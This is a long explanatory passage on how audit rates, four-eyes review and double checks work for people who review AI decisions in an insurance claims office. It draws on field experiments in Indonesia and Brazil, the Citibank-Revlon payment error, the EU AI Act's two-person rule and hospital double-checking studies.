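An organisation should announce its audit rate but not which files or days the auditors will choose. Von Stengel studies an inspector who has fewer inspections than days and faces someone who can count the visits. Suppose an auditor can make one visit in a five-day week, and an officer loses as much by being caught as they would gain from one successful offence. If their interests are directly opposed, the auditor's best strategy is to visit on Monday with a probability of one in six. If the visit is still unused, the probability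 rises to one in five on Tuesday, one in four on Wednesday and one in three on Thursday, and on Friday the auditor goes for certain. This makes the visit hard to predict, but after a Monday visit the officers know that nobody will check them until the following week.

The insurer can avoid this by giving every file its own 4% chance of an audit, however many the auditors have already reopened that month, but their workload would then be uneven. With 10,000 files, the number of audits would usually fall between about 360 and 440.

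A board that wants to hold auditors to the announced rate has to count audits as well as findings. If audits catch half of the skipped files they examine, two reports of skipping in a month could come from 400 audits in an office that skips 1% of files, or from 20 audits in one that skips 20%. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?*, a theoretical paper on delegated monitoring, models an authority that sees only how many offenders its agent detects. It shows that when several levels of effort produce the same number of detections, the authority can only get the agent to exert the lowest of those levels, unless the agent strongly wants to stop the offending for its own sake. Raising the penalty can then reduce deterrence.

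### Road audits in Indonesia

The best evidence on how audits change behaviour comes from public spending. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) reports a randomised experiment in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel. The government normally audited about 4% of such projects. After the villages received their funding but before they started building, Olken's team told a randomly chosen group of them that government auditors would certainly come and would read out their findings at a public village meeting.

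To measure how much money went missing, engineers dug ten holes in each road to see how much material it contained, and surveyors asked about local prices and wages. Olken compared the resulting cost with what the village had reported spending. Some sand blows away even without theft, so he also built four short test roads to measure normal losses.

In villages that expected the usual 4% audit rate, 27.7% of road spending was missing, compared with 19.2% in villages that were certain they would be audited. Overall, Olken estimates a drop of about eight percentage points, or 30% of the original level. The estimate for roads alone is somewhat fragile, since one way of adjusting for differences between areas reduces it to 4.8 points, which could be due to chance. When he included related structures such as culverts, the reduction stayed at about nine points under every adjustment. The working-paper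 version of *Monitoring Corruption* concludes that the audits were cost-effective.

The prospect of an audit seems to have mattered more than the auditors' visits. Auditors visited some villages both during and after construction, and the results there did not differ significantly from those in villages they visited only after the engineers had measured the road.

Even when an audit was certain, almost a fifth of the money went missing. Olken found that the auditors did recognise poor administration, and that villages with better audit scores had less money missing. The auditors reported a problem in 90% of villages, but most of the problems were procedural, such as an irregular ledger or a missing receipt, and did not prove theft. Prosecutions of village officials were rare. Audits had the largest effect where the village head faced re-election within two years. Olken estimates that only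 about 6% was missing in those villages. In terms of the inspection game, *q* had risen to 1, but *d* and *F* were still low for most officials.

The auditors did not examine who worked on the road, and some officials may have found another way to profit by hiring relatives. In audited villages, relatives of the project head were 14 percentage points more likely to have paid work on the road. The average for all households surveyed was 30%. Olken considers the possibility that officials facing an audit wanted workers they could trust, but thinks nepotism is more likely.

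### Brazil's audit lottery

Few organisations can audit everything, so an experiment with a lower audit rate is closer to their situation. From 2003, Brazil's federal comptroller used public lotteries to choose which municipalities to audit. A team of 10 to 15 auditors then spent one or two weeks in each chosen municipality, checking a random selection of federally funded projects. On average, a municipality had a 1.3% chance of being chosen in any one lottery. Over a mayor's term, the chance ranged from 8.6% to 26.4%, depending on the state.

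Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, found that a past audit reduced later corruption by 8% and made legal action against a municipality 20% more likely. They compared municipalities that had been audited before with others selected by the same lottery that had not. Because chance determined both the earlier and the later audits, the two groups should otherwise have been alike.

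The reduction seems to come from mayors learning that audits were a real risk. Municipalities also had less corruption when a neighbour had been audited, but only if they had local media to report it. In municipalities with a local AM radio station, each additional audited neighbour was associated with a 7.5% reduction in corruption. Using a model of mayors' decisions, Avis and colleagues attribute 72% of the effect to fear of legal consequences, and much less to voters removing corrupt mayors. The same model predicts that making audits 10% more likely would reduce corruption by 14.6% among first-term mayors and 9.3% among second-term mayors.

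Audits had no clear effect on mismanagement, such as badly stored medicines or incomplete forms. The estimate is imprecise, compatible with anything from a fall of about 10% to a rise of about 6%, so mismanagement may have fallen as much as corruption did. The result fits the idea that audits deter deliberate wrongdoing better than they cure incompetence, but does not establish it.

An experiment by Zamboni and Litschig, which Avis and colleagues summarise, comes closest to testing an announced audit rate. In May 2009 Brazil's comptroller told 120 municipalities that it would audit 30 of them, chosen at random, a year later. That raised their audit risk by about 20 percentage points, and the share of purchasing processes with waste or corruption fell by about a fifth.

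### From public money to claims files

There seems to be no comparable field experiment on people who review AI output. The nearest test is Lijo's, in which the reviewer was an AI. When told the drafting system's true error rate, the reviewer checked either everything or nothing, rather than checking gradually more as the rate rose. It switched close to the point where checking became worthwhile, much as the inspection game predicts. People are unlikely to switch so close to that point.

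Officials in Indonesia and Brazil were responding to the risk of being exposed for taking money. An officer who skips files may just have too many to review, and will then weigh a reprimand for skipping against one for missing the daily target. Audits will not help much unless the insurer also lowers the target.

Audits might also make some reviewers work less willingly, as some participants did in Falk and Kosfeld's experiments when someone controlled them. Reviewers may become careless about whatever the auditors do not check, much as the Indonesian officials may have turned to hiring relatives.

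Audits should work better on claims officers than on mayors in one respect, because an officer closes 750 files a week and a mayor may go a whole term without an audit. Suppose auditors reopen only 1% of files and, when a reopened file was not properly reviewed, detect this half of the time. An officer who skips every review then has a 98% chance of being caught within a week, while one who skips one in twenty has only about a 17% chance in any given week. A modest audit rate can therefore quickly find officers who have stopped reviewing altogether. The rate of 4% or more calculated earlier is needed mainly to deter officers who skip occasionally.

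### When AI multiplies the decisions

Insurance Thought Leadership's *Why Human Audits of AI Decisions Fail* argues that sampling weakens as AI speeds up the work. Its example is an insurer that made 1,000 decisions a week before introducing AI and 5,000 afterwards. The review team does not grow fivefold, so the share it samples falls from 10% to 5%. The insurer can still say that people review a sample, but most decisions get no scrutiny.

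Auditing a smaller share of decisions does not in itself make the estimated error rate less precise, because precision depends almost entirely on the number of files in the sample. For the same reason, a poll of 1,000 people works about as well for a large country as for a small one. In this example, the number audited rises from 100 a week to 250. If 5% of decisions are wrong, the margin of error shrinks from about four percentage points to less than three.

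The objection is much stronger for catching individual mistakes. At an error rate of 5%, the insurer used to make 50 wrong decisions a week, and the audit missed 45 of them. It now makes 250, and the audit misses about 238. If one decision a week does grave harm, such as refusing urgent surgery, an audit of 5% of files has a 93% chance of including at least one such case over a year. The insurer will probably learn that it has a problem, but the audit will miss about 49 of the 52 refusals. The insurer needs to check decisions like these before the refusal goes out. The article similarly advises organisations to settle which decisions AI may make before they choose an audit percentage.

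Subgroups also need their own samples. If a region accounts for 2% of claims, a random sample of 250 will contain about five files from it, too few to reveal that the AI has started misreading that region's invoices. An insurer with 20 regions needs 59 files from each, or 1,180 in total, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error in a given region where the error rate is 5%.

Auditors also learn little about a new AI model from decisions sampled before the supplier introduced it. Insurance Thought Leadership recommends setting a basic level of review according to risk and deciding in advance what will trigger more, such as a new model, a jump in overrides, a rise in complaints or unexpected differences between groups of customers.

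### Auditors who know the first answer

An auditor who reopens a claim usually sees that the AI recommended paying it and that an officer agreed. If this makes the auditor more inclined to agree too, the audit will understate the error rate. For example, if 5% of decisions are wrong and an auditor recognises 80% of the errors, the reported rate will be 4%. If seeing the earlier answers reduces the share recognised to 40%, the reported rate will fall to 2%, and the office will appear to have improved.

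The insurer could prevent this with a blind audit. The auditor would get the original invoices, photographs and policy, record a decision, and only then see what the AI and the officer had decided. When the answers differ, the auditor may be wrong, so the insurer should ask a third person to settle the matter without saying who gave which answer.

A blind audit takes longer because the auditor has to decide the claim from scratch. It also cannot show whether the officer read the file, since that evidence is in the officer's notes and the log of opened documents. The auditor should look at the notes and log only after recording their own decision.

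The insurer could measure how much the earlier answers influence its auditors by randomly choosing which audits are blind and comparing the error rates reported in the two groups. But it would need more than a thousand audits of each kind to reliably distinguish a reported rate of 4% from one of 2%.

### Findings without consequences

If an officer faces no consequence when an audit exposes them, *F* is zero and no audit rate is high enough to deter skipping. The consequence can be something other than a fine. For Indonesian village heads it was partly the risk of losing an election, and for an officer it might be a conversation with a manager followed by closer checks. Officers should face it for skipping reviews, not for honest misses.

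Organisations can also ignore what an audit shows about them. *Human review*, part of an audit toolkit from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, advises them to write down the sampling method, sample size, target accuracy and tolerance, and to report the results to senior management. If an insurer sets its tolerance at 2% before the audit, a manager who gets a result of 3% cannot easily decide afterwards that 3% is normal. The toolkit also asks whether reviewers have a manageable caseload, and an excessive caseload is often the cause of a poor result.

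Correcting only the files that auditors opened fixes few of the errors. In the earlier example, auditors found 21 of an estimated 145 errors, so about 124 customers would still have the wrong decision. The insurer can find more of them by looking for what caused the errors. If 15 of the 20 high-risk errors involved invoices from a garage that had recently changed their layout, the insurer can re-examine every claim with an invoice from that garage.

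## Four-eyes review: what a second person can add

For decisions that cannot wait for an audit, such as a refusal to pay for urgent surgery, the insurer can use four-eyes review, which requires a second person to check or approve an action before it takes effect. Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, notes that bodies such as Transparency International and the OECD recommend the rule to prevent corruption, although he could find no evidence that it works.

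Several similar arrangements also involve another person, but give that person a different job.

| Arrangement | What the other person does | Example in the claims office |
|---|---|---|
| Four-eyes review | Checks or approves a decision before it takes effect | A second officer must approve any refusal above €10,000. |
| Separation of duties | Carries out a different step of the process | One employee registers a garage's bank details and another pays its invoices. |
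| Joint authorisation | Releases the action together with someone else | Two managers must both enter a code before a payment leaves. |
| Second opinion | Advises the person who decides | An officer asks a surveyor about the damage, then decides alone. |
| Appeal | Reconsiders a decision after someone objects | A claimant asks another team to look again. |
| Committee | Discusses the case and shares one decision | Five people vote on a disputed claim. |

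These arrangements are easy to confuse because any of them can leave two names in the log. Two managers who both enter a code may each assume that the other has read the file. Internal control guidance from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) lists approvals and authorisations separately from verification and reconciliation, and a bank can collect many approvals without verifying anything. In *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), a study of second opinions on AI recommendations, the original decision-maker can ignore the advice.

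People can also disagree about what their signature means. *Procedural and documentation variations in intravenous infusion administration* describes an English hospital trust where, under the policy, the second signature was supposed to confirm the patient, the drug and the pump settings, but nurses thought it covered only the contents of the bag or syringe.

### Mistakes and abuse

Organisations add a second person either to catch honest mistakes or to stop someone from abusing their position, and these aims require different designs.

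Suppose an officer has misread an exclusion in a policy. A second reviewer is most likely to catch this if they know such policies well, work from the original documents and have not heard the officer's view. Whether the two are friends does not matter much. Once both have recorded an answer, they should talk, because one may have seen a clause the other overlooked.

Now suppose the officer approves an invented claim from a cousin. The forged invoice agrees with the forged accident report, so an expert who rereads the file may find nothing wrong. To stop the payment, the second person needs the power to block it and information from outside the file, such as a list of the officer's relatives. The officer should not be able to choose the second person. Friendship between the two now matters a great deal, and talking beforehand gives them a chance to agree on how to split the money.

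An insurer that wants both kinds of protection could have software pick the second officer at random from those who know that type of claim, and keep the two officers from talking until both have answered.

### The arithmetic of two reviewers

Let *a* be the first officer's catch rate, and *b* the share of the errors the first officer missed that the second officer catches. Together they catch:

*a* + (1 − *a*) · *b*

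If each officer catches 70% of errors and their misses are independent, *b* is also 70%. The first officer catches 70 errors out of 100, the second catches 21 of the remaining 30, and the pair catches 91%. But both officers may tend to miss the same kinds of errors. If the second officer catches only 30% of what the first missed, the pair catches 79%.

Sharing responsibility can also make each person try less hard, which psychologists call social loafing. If loafing cuts each officer's catch rate by a quarter, from 70% to 52.5%, two otherwise independent officers catch about 77% of errors (1 − 0.475²). If it cuts the rate by more than about 35%, the pair catches fewer errors than one officer who knows they are working alone.

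The two problems can also occur together. If the first officer catches 52.5% and the second officer's 30% also drops by a quarter, to 22.5%, the pair catches only 63%.

Suppose the AI makes three errors among an officer's 150 files each day, and each missed error costs €2,000. A second officer who reads every file costs €300 a day in wages. This officer reduces losses from missed errors by about €1,260 a day if the two officers' misses are independent, and by about €540 if *b* is 30%. When both problems occur, the insurer pays the extra wages and loses about €400 a day more to missed errors than with one officer.

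### Parallel, sequential, independent and primed

In a parallel check, both officers get the same file and someone compares their answers. In a sequential check, the second officer gets the file only after the first has finished. This saves time if the second officer skips files the first has rejected, but it also means that a smaller share of the files they read contain errors. If 5% of files contain an error and the first officer catches 70% of them, only about 1.6% of the files that move on contain one. People are more likely to miss rare targets, so the second officer's catch rate may fall for that reason alone.

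A check is independent if the second person doesn't know the first result, and primed if they have seen or heard it. Parallel checks are not always independent, since officers at neighbouring desks can ask each other what they think. A sequential check can be independent if the software hides the first officer's answer. But if the software passes on only approved files, the second officer can infer the answer from the file's arrival. The insurer can prevent this by mixing in some files the first officer rejected.

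Primed checks are quicker, and a note such as "look at the date on the second invoice" can point the second person to the right place. But people also tend to do primed checks when the rule requires independent ones. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of hospital practice, cites observations in which nurses did over 90% of the required double checks but only about 1% of them fully independently.

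### Why two people miss the same errors

Keeping officers apart does not make their misses statistically independent, because some errors are harder to see than others. Suppose that of 100 errors, 60 are plain and 40 are subtle, and that each officer catches 57 of the plain ones and 13 of the subtle ones, or 70 in all. The first officer leaves 3 plain errors and 27 subtle ones. At the same rates, the second officer catches about 12 of these 30. Together they catch about 82% of the errors, compared with 91% if their misses were independent.

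A common cause can make this much worse. If the same trainer wrongly taught both officers that a policy covers flood damage, both will approve the same bad claims. If the claims screen cuts off the last page of long invoices, no officer using that screen will find a mistake on that page, however many officers review the claim.

The AI's recommendation is also a common cause, because two officers who have never spoken are both primed if each opens the file and sees "pay". The insurer could hide the recommendation from the second officer, as in a blind audit. Answering first did not help the physicians in the heart-sound study, but they then saw the advice and could change their answers. A second officer who never sees the recommendation cannot give up a correct answer because of it. The insurer could also choose a second officer with different training, such as a former mechanic for repair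 claims, and show that officer the original documents instead of the AI's summary.

The insurer can measure how far two officers' misses overlap by giving both the same planted errors. If each misses 30 out of 100 and their misses are independent, about nine errors should get past both. If 21 get past both, the second officer catches only 30% of the errors the first missed. The insurer would then do better to change what the second officer sees or knows than to add a third officer like the other two.

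### Citibank's payment to Revlon's lenders

In August 2020 Citibank was administering a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon. It meant to pass on about $7.8 million in interest to the lenders, but sent them about $894 million, mostly its own money, as if Revlon had repaid the whole loan. Three people handled the payment under what the bank called "six-eye" review. The trial judge, Jesse Furman, described how the review failed in a February 2021 opinion.

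The bank's loan software required staff to enter the transaction as a full repayment and then divert the principal (the sum originally lent) to an internal "wash account" so that it stayed in the bank. According to the manual, they had to enter the wash account in three fields, "principal", "front" and "fund". The "maker", who typed in the payment, entered it only under "principal". The "checker", Arokia Raj, reviewed the entry and passed it. Raj then emailed the "approver", Vincent Fratta, to ask for final approval, noting that the principal was set to go to the wash account. Fratta replied that it looked good.

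All three believed that filling in one field was enough. As Raj completed the payment, the software warned that funds would leave the bank but did not give the amount. Some money was supposed to leave the bank, so the warning matched what Raj expected.

Three reviewers who each have an independent 70% chance of catching an error will miss only 2.7% of errors. But Fratta added almost nothing because he shared the belief that had caused the error, and the email he received repeated that belief. Another colleague with the same training would probably have approved the payment too. Someone who knew nothing about wash accounts could have stopped the payment by comparing the total about to leave the bank with the $7.8 million due, if the software had shown that total. Staff discovered the mistake the next day, after the money had left the bank.

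None of the three was trying to steal, so a rule designed to stop one dishonest employee from acting alone was of little use. FX News Group's *Citibank presents witness list in $900M payment error lawsuit* reports that Fratta was to testify that he had intended to send only the interest.

Furman ruled that lenders who had refused to return about $500 million could keep it. An appeals court ruled for Citibank in September 2022 (Mayer Brown's *2nd Circ Gives Citi Win in 500M Revlon Wire Transfer Fight* (2022)), and that December the bank settled with all ten lenders still in the dispute (Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* (2020)). The lawsuit was about who was entitled to the money, so the reversal does not change the account of how the approvals failed.

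### The AI Act's two-person rule

The EU's AI Act requires four-eyes review for one kind of AI, remote biometric identification. As Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 17* sets out, these systems identify people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a reference database. Where the law allows it, a stadium might use one to look for banned supporters in the crowd.

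Under Article 14(5), an organisation using such a system may not act on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. This requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum uses if EU or national law considers it disproportionate, but the rest of Article 14 still does (European Commission's *Article 14*). The 2026 amendments to the Act kept the two-person rule but delayed it and the other requirements for this class of system until 2 December 2027, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

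The exception covers some of the uses where a wrong match can do most harm, such as the mistaken arrest in Detroit.

Even where the rule applies, it is unclear how independent the two people must be. "Separately" suggests two distinct checks, but Article 14(5) does not forbid the second person from seeing the first one's answer. Recital 73, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, allows both people to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator. It also says that the rule should not cause unnecessary burden or delay, and that it could be enough for the system to log the separate verifications automatically (Holistic AI's *Recital 73*). Two stadium guards could look at the same pair of photographs and the same "94% match" on one screen, and each press "confirm". The log would show two verifications even if the guards had simply accepted the system's result and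 each other's judgement.

### Whether two people are enough

Laux discussed the two-person rule when the Act was still a draft that didn't explain why biometric identification needed two people. He suggested reading the rule as a protection against bad motives, since a guard with a grudge could not act alone. If the aim was better judgement, he argued, the Act should require a third person, because a group of two is almost always too small to gain from pooling its members' views. Recital 73 of the final Act justifies the rule by the serious consequences of an incorrect match. This suggests that the drafters wanted to catch mistakes, and Laux thought two people were too few for that.

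Laux is right about majority votes, in which two people can only agree or tie. But Article 14(5) gives each person a veto, because the organisation cannot act until both have confirmed the match. Suppose the stadium's system produces 1,000 alerts, of which 100 are false, and each guard rejects 70% of false matches and confirms 95% of correct ones. If the guards judge independently, one guard would act on 30 false matches, two guards with a veto would act on nine, and a majority of three would act on about 22.

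Because either guard can veto a match, two guards would confirm only about 812 of the 900 correct matches, compared with 855 for one guard and about 893 for a majority of three. Two people are enough if the main worry is stopping innocent visitors. If missing a banned supporter matters nearly as much, Laux's third person is worth having. All these figures assume that the guards judge independently, and two guards sharing a screen might confirm 20 false matches or more.

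Two people can also average their numerical estimates instead of voting. If two officers value a repair independently, tend to make errors of similar size and don't share a tendency to guess too high or too low, averaging their figures reduces the typical error by about 29%. Larger groups may also gain from discussion. *Better Together?* (2025), which reports a field experiment with a child protection algorithm, cites earlier research in which groups with AI support made better and fairer decisions than individuals, but its own experiment could not compare the two directly.

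### Does a second person deter abuse?

In principle, requiring two people to agree protects against abuse. If two officials would each take a bribe with a probability of 50%, and they decide independently, both will agree to take it only 25% of the time.

Schikora tested this with 192 participants in Munich. In each round of the game, a participant playing a briber could send money to an official, who could return a favour worth 16 points. The favour cost the official 4 points and the public 24, taken from other participants' earnings or a donation to Doctors Without Borders. In some groups one official decided alone, while in others two officials had to agree. If the two still disagreed after a one-minute online chat, the honest choice took effect.

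Adding the second official increased corruption. With one official, 25% of possible deals succeeded. With two, 47% succeeded when each received the full bribe and 42% when they had to split it. Participants stayed with the same partners for ten rounds, and Schikora concludes that pairs were better than individuals at working out that exchanging favours would be profitable in the long run.

Talking seems to be part of the reason. In *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle*, Horten (2018) varied only whether the two officials could chat for 30 seconds. Without the chat, officials accepted 50% of the bribes they were offered, and both accepted in 25% of cases, as expected if they decided independently. With the chat, individual acceptance hardly changed, at 52%, but both accepted in 41% of cases. This is a student's seminar paper whose participants played for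 snacks, so it deserves little weight alone, but it illustrates how a second check can lose much of its value even when neither person has become more dishonest.

Other results are mixed. In *Do two bribe less than one?*, Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019) put the two people on the side that pays the bribe. The four-eyes rule had no effect when participants played once, but reduced bribes when they played repeatedly. Horten points out that these participants could not communicate. In *Easier Together*, Verbel (2024) found that people were more willing to take part in bribery, which needs a partner, than to embezzle alone for the same outcome. Some people may find wrongdoing easier when they share the responsibility.

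In Schikora's and Horten's games, officials could not report each other. A claims officer who proposes a fraud to a colleague risks dismissal if the colleague tells a manager, so a second person may deter more fraud in an office than in these experiments. That depends on the officer not knowing in advance who the second person will be, because a dishonest officer who always works with the same colleague has months to find out whether that colleague would take part.

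### Ties, seniority and traded approvals

Under Article 14(5), the organisation does not act on a match if the two reviewers disagree. The insurer cannot handle a disputed claim that way, because it must eventually pay or refuse, and leaving the claim open hurts the customer.

The insurer could send disagreements to a third officer, who would read only those files. But if this officer is no better than the others, a majority vote replaces the veto. Of 100 errors, both officers catch 49 and only one catches another 42. A third officer who sides with the right colleague 70% of the time would confirm about 29 of those 42, so the insurer would catch 78 errors instead of 91, though it would also reject fewer sound recommendations. A specialist who is right 90% of the time would raise the total to about 87. The specialist should see both arguments without names, particularly if one is a manager's.

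A junior officer may hesitate to contradict a manager who has already approved a claim. If the junior would notice 70% of the errors the manager missed but speaks up about only half of them, the pair catches 80.5% instead of 91%. Putting the manager second avoids this, but the junior may then rely on the manager to find any mistakes, and the manager may read only the junior's summary. FX News Group reports that Raj worked under Fratta's supervision at Citibank. Both men misunderstood the software in the same way, so deference does not explain that failure, but the arrangement would have made it harder to object if either had been in doubt. The insurer can reduce the problem by having both people answer before either sees the other's view, or by taking the second reviewer from a team with a different manager.

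Colleagues of equal rank can end up approving each other's files without question, even if they never discuss it. An officer who questions a colleague's files loses time and goodwill, and can expect the colleague to be just as strict in return. If neither asks questions, both finish earlier. Programmers who approve one another's code face the same temptation.

The insurer can look for such trades in its logs. Suppose officers usually reject 4% of the files that colleagues send them, but one officer has approved 100 files in a row from the same colleague. For a given pair, the chance of this happening by luck is about 1.7%. But an office of ten has 90 combinations of sender and checker, so one or two would show such a run even if everyone worked honestly. The insurer should therefore re-examine some of those 100 files before accusing anyone.

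Random assignment makes it harder for officers to keep trading favours, because they cannot tell who will check their next file. The software can also hide the first officer's name, although people in a small office soon learn to recognise one another's notes.

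## What experiments and hospitals show about second checks

The earlier example of two claims officers used an assumed figure for social loafing, a cut of a quarter in each officer's catch rate. Psychologists at the Technical University of Berlin have measured social loafing in people who monitor automated systems, a task close to reviewing AI. Most evidence from real workplaces comes from hospitals, where two nurses often have to check a drug before a patient receives it.

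### Two people watching one machine

In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016), 36 people ran a simulated chemical plant for about 48 minutes. They ordered chemicals and changed coolant while monitoring an automated system that controlled a series of reaction chambers. For each chamber, the system displayed a diagnosis, such as "temperature high", and the action it was about to take. Participants could verify the diagnosis by opening two raw readings. If they did nothing for five seconds, the chamber disappeared from the screen and another soon followed.

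One group had sole responsibility for the monitoring. The researchers told the other group that a partner at the next workstation was monitoring the same chambers, and that only the pair's joint result would count. A partition kept partners from seeing each other's screens, and they were not allowed to talk.

On average, people working alone fully checked 112 of the 144 diagnoses, and people with a partner checked 85. Together, two partners covered 125, not significantly more than one person working alone. Two people who each checked 112, chosen independently, would have covered about 137. The experiment was small, so it could have missed a modest benefit from a second person. But the gap between the groups also widened during the session, because people working alone checked slightly more and people with a partner checked slightly less.

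The automated system never failed in that experiment, so the results could not show how many failures people would miss. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) measured this in two further experiments with a similar task. People who worked with a partner and expected only a team result found 25% fewer failures than people who worked alone, and pairs together did no better than one person working alone.

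Even if loafing cuts each person's catch rate by a quarter, two people who miss failures independently would still catch more than one person working alone, unless that person catches about 89% of failures or more. If catch rates in the experiments were lower than that, then probably either the partners also tended to miss the same failures or the benefit was too small to detect.

Other participants also had a partner but expected individual feedback on their performance after the experiment. They monitored about as carefully as people working alone, and their pairs did show an advantage. *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* (Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel, 2013) had already reported the same pattern. People who shared the task without individual feedback checked the system less than those who expected it, and were more likely to miss a surprise failure.

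In Cymek, Jahn and Manzey's experiment, neither partner could see what the other had done, and people still loafed. Keeping two claims officers apart can stop one from influencing the other's answer, but it does not make either look harder. The psychologists Karau and Williams found that people loaf more when nobody can identify their contribution, when the task seems unimportant, when their partner is good at the task, and when their work duplicates the partner's. A second officer who rechecks a reliable colleague's files, with both names on the result, may meet all four conditions.

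Adding more people can make this worse. In a calculation by the political scientist Scott Sagan, which Cymek and colleagues cite, each additional person makes the others about 15% less reliable. Teams of two or three still do better than one person, but a large enough team does worse.

### Checking after someone else

Those partners worked at the same time, but a second officer usually gets a file after the first has finished. Cymek and Manzey (2022) tested this arrangement with people who checked the quality of chemical products one after the other. The second person could see how well the first had done. When the first person made almost no mistakes, the second checked less and less often, and missed more of the remaining defects than people who checked alone.

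Hiding the first person's results from the second would make it harder for the second to learn that their partner is reliable. But an officer who rarely finds an error in a colleague's files will eventually learn this anyway.

*Lean back or lean in?* (2023), from the same university, replaced the human partner with a robot. Students searched 320 images of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. Each image was blurred except for a small square that they moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record where the students looked and for how long. One group worked alone, while the other received boards on which an industrial robot had supposedly already marked the defects. Every defect in the first 240 images was marked, but five defects in the last 80 were not.

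Students working alone found 4.2 of those five defects on average, and students working after the robot found 3.3. Both groups uncovered about 90% of each image, spent about the same time on it, and said they had tried hard. The researchers suggest that students in the robot group kept moving the square but paid less attention to what it revealed. If claims officers do the same, they will catch a smaller share of errors while the insurer's records of review times and opened documents look normal, but planted errors would reveal the problem.

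The evidence for this is thin, coming from 42 students and five defects, and the difference was statistically significant only when tested in the predicted direction. Loafing may also be the wrong explanation. Students in the robot group had seen no unmarked defects in 240 images, so by the last block they were searching for something rare, and people miss rare targets more often even when they work alone.

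### Double checks in a Sydney hospital

Nurses began double-checking drugs in the 1960s, when American hospitals borrowed the idea of redundancy from engineering. Westbrook writes in *Outdated, overused and ineffective* (2026) that nobody had tested whether double-checking worked on a ward. Westbrook's team carried out one of the largest studies of the practice at a children's hospital in Sydney in 2016.

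The hospital's policy required two nurses to check most drugs independently, without sharing details of the drug beforehand, and included a flow chart of who should do what. Trained observers followed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 children, and recorded how each check was done. A reviewer who did not know which doses had been double-checked then compared what the observers saw with the patients' charts. The reviewer counted any departure from the doctor's order, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy as an error, except for timing.

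The policy required a double check for 3,563 of these doses. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* reports that nurses did an independent check for 1.0% of them, a primed check for 92.5%, and an incomplete check or none for the other 6.5%.

Doses with a completed double check had 72 errors per 100, compared with 71 for doses without one. After the researchers allowed for 13 characteristics of the patients, nurses and circumstances, the odds of an error were 11% lower with a double check. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 21% higher, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Errors in double-checked doses were also no less serious than errors in the other doses.

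The study shows that a detailed policy, which nurses appeared to follow over 90% of the time, almost never produced the kind of check it described. It does not prove that mandatory double checks were useless. Only 231 doses went without a complete check, so the interval is wide and leaves room for a worthwhile benefit. The study also does not show whether independent checks work, because there were only 36 of them.

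Each check also took the second nurse an average of 6.4 minutes, not counting the time spent finding that nurse. The researchers estimated that this added up to 133 hours a day across the hospital and cost about A$2.7 million a year.

### When nurses chose to check

For the other 1,577 doses, a double check was optional, and nurses asked for one 26% of the time. The doses for which they asked had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 for the rest. After the same adjustments, the odds of an error were 29% lower when nurses asked for a check, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

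One explanation is that a nurse who asks for a check has a reason to want one, perhaps because the calculation looks odd or the drug is unfamiliar. The second nurse then has a real question to answer, and the first has not handed over responsibility just to satisfy a rule. Nurses with less than two years' experience were more likely to ask, which fits this explanation. Only seven of the 416 voluntary checks were independent, so if these checks did prevent errors, primed checks can be useful too.

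But the nurses decided which doses to double-check, so the check may not have caused the difference. Nurses were more likely to ask for one when they were not multitasking, and a nurse with only one thing to do may make fewer mistakes anyway. The researchers could adjust for multitasking and experience but not for how conscientious a nurse was. The comparison could also understate the benefit of checking if nurses asked for help mainly with difficult doses.

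An insurer could settle this question better than the hospital did. It could let officers request a second opinion whenever they like, but have the software grant only a random half of the requests on low-value claims. Officers would have been equally worried about the files in both halves, so any difference in errors would come from the second opinion.

### A randomised trial of independent checks

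In 2026 Westbrook's team published the first trial to compare independent double checks with single checks. In 41 two-hour simulations, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals prepared sets of drugs in which the researchers had planted errors. Each nurse worked under both arrangements, in random order. The 1,160 doses provided 640 opportunities to detect an error.

| | Single check | Independent double check |
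|---|---|---|
| All nurses | 66.3% of errors caught | 77.7% |
| Less than five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% |
| Five years or more | 63.2% | 82.5% |

The double check caught more errors overall, but fewer than two nurses working independently should catch. If each catches 66.3% of errors and their misses are unrelated, the pair should catch about 89%. Part of the shortfall came from loafing. According to Westbrook, nurses were 10% less likely to detect a planted error when working in a pair than when checking alone.

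Only experienced nurses benefited. For the less experienced, the difference between 73.0% and 67.0% could be due to chance, so the trial does not show that a second nurse made them worse. They did loaf more, however. Their detection rate was 26% higher when they checked alone than when they were the first checker of a pair. It is unclear why the experienced nurses improved so much. They had more to gain because they caught fewer errors than their junior colleagues when working alone, but it is also unclear why they did worse alone.

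The researchers could not assign experience at random, so the two groups may also have differed in other ways. The simulation also contained far more detectable errors than most reviewers see in their work. The double check added about five minutes to each set of drugs, and nurses overwhelmingly said that independent checks were not feasible on a busy ward.

Other experiments support independent checking but don't establish how much it helps. McMullan, Aryal and colleagues (2026), in *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task*, asked 198 people working in pairs to spot trains that were on the wrong route. Pairs who checked independently were more accurate than pairs who checked together. The study compared two kinds of double check, so it cannot show whether either was better than one person checking alone.

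Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018), in *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, compared pairs of nurses with single checkers in a simulated emergency. Only seven of the 21 pairs who double-checked found the planted errors, compared with two of the 22 in the single-check group. In some pairs, the first nurse raised a concern and the second wrongly gave reassurance or hurried things along. Talking can therefore lead a pair to let through an error that one of them has already noticed, which is another reason to have both people write down an answer before they talk.

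### Should hospitals stop?

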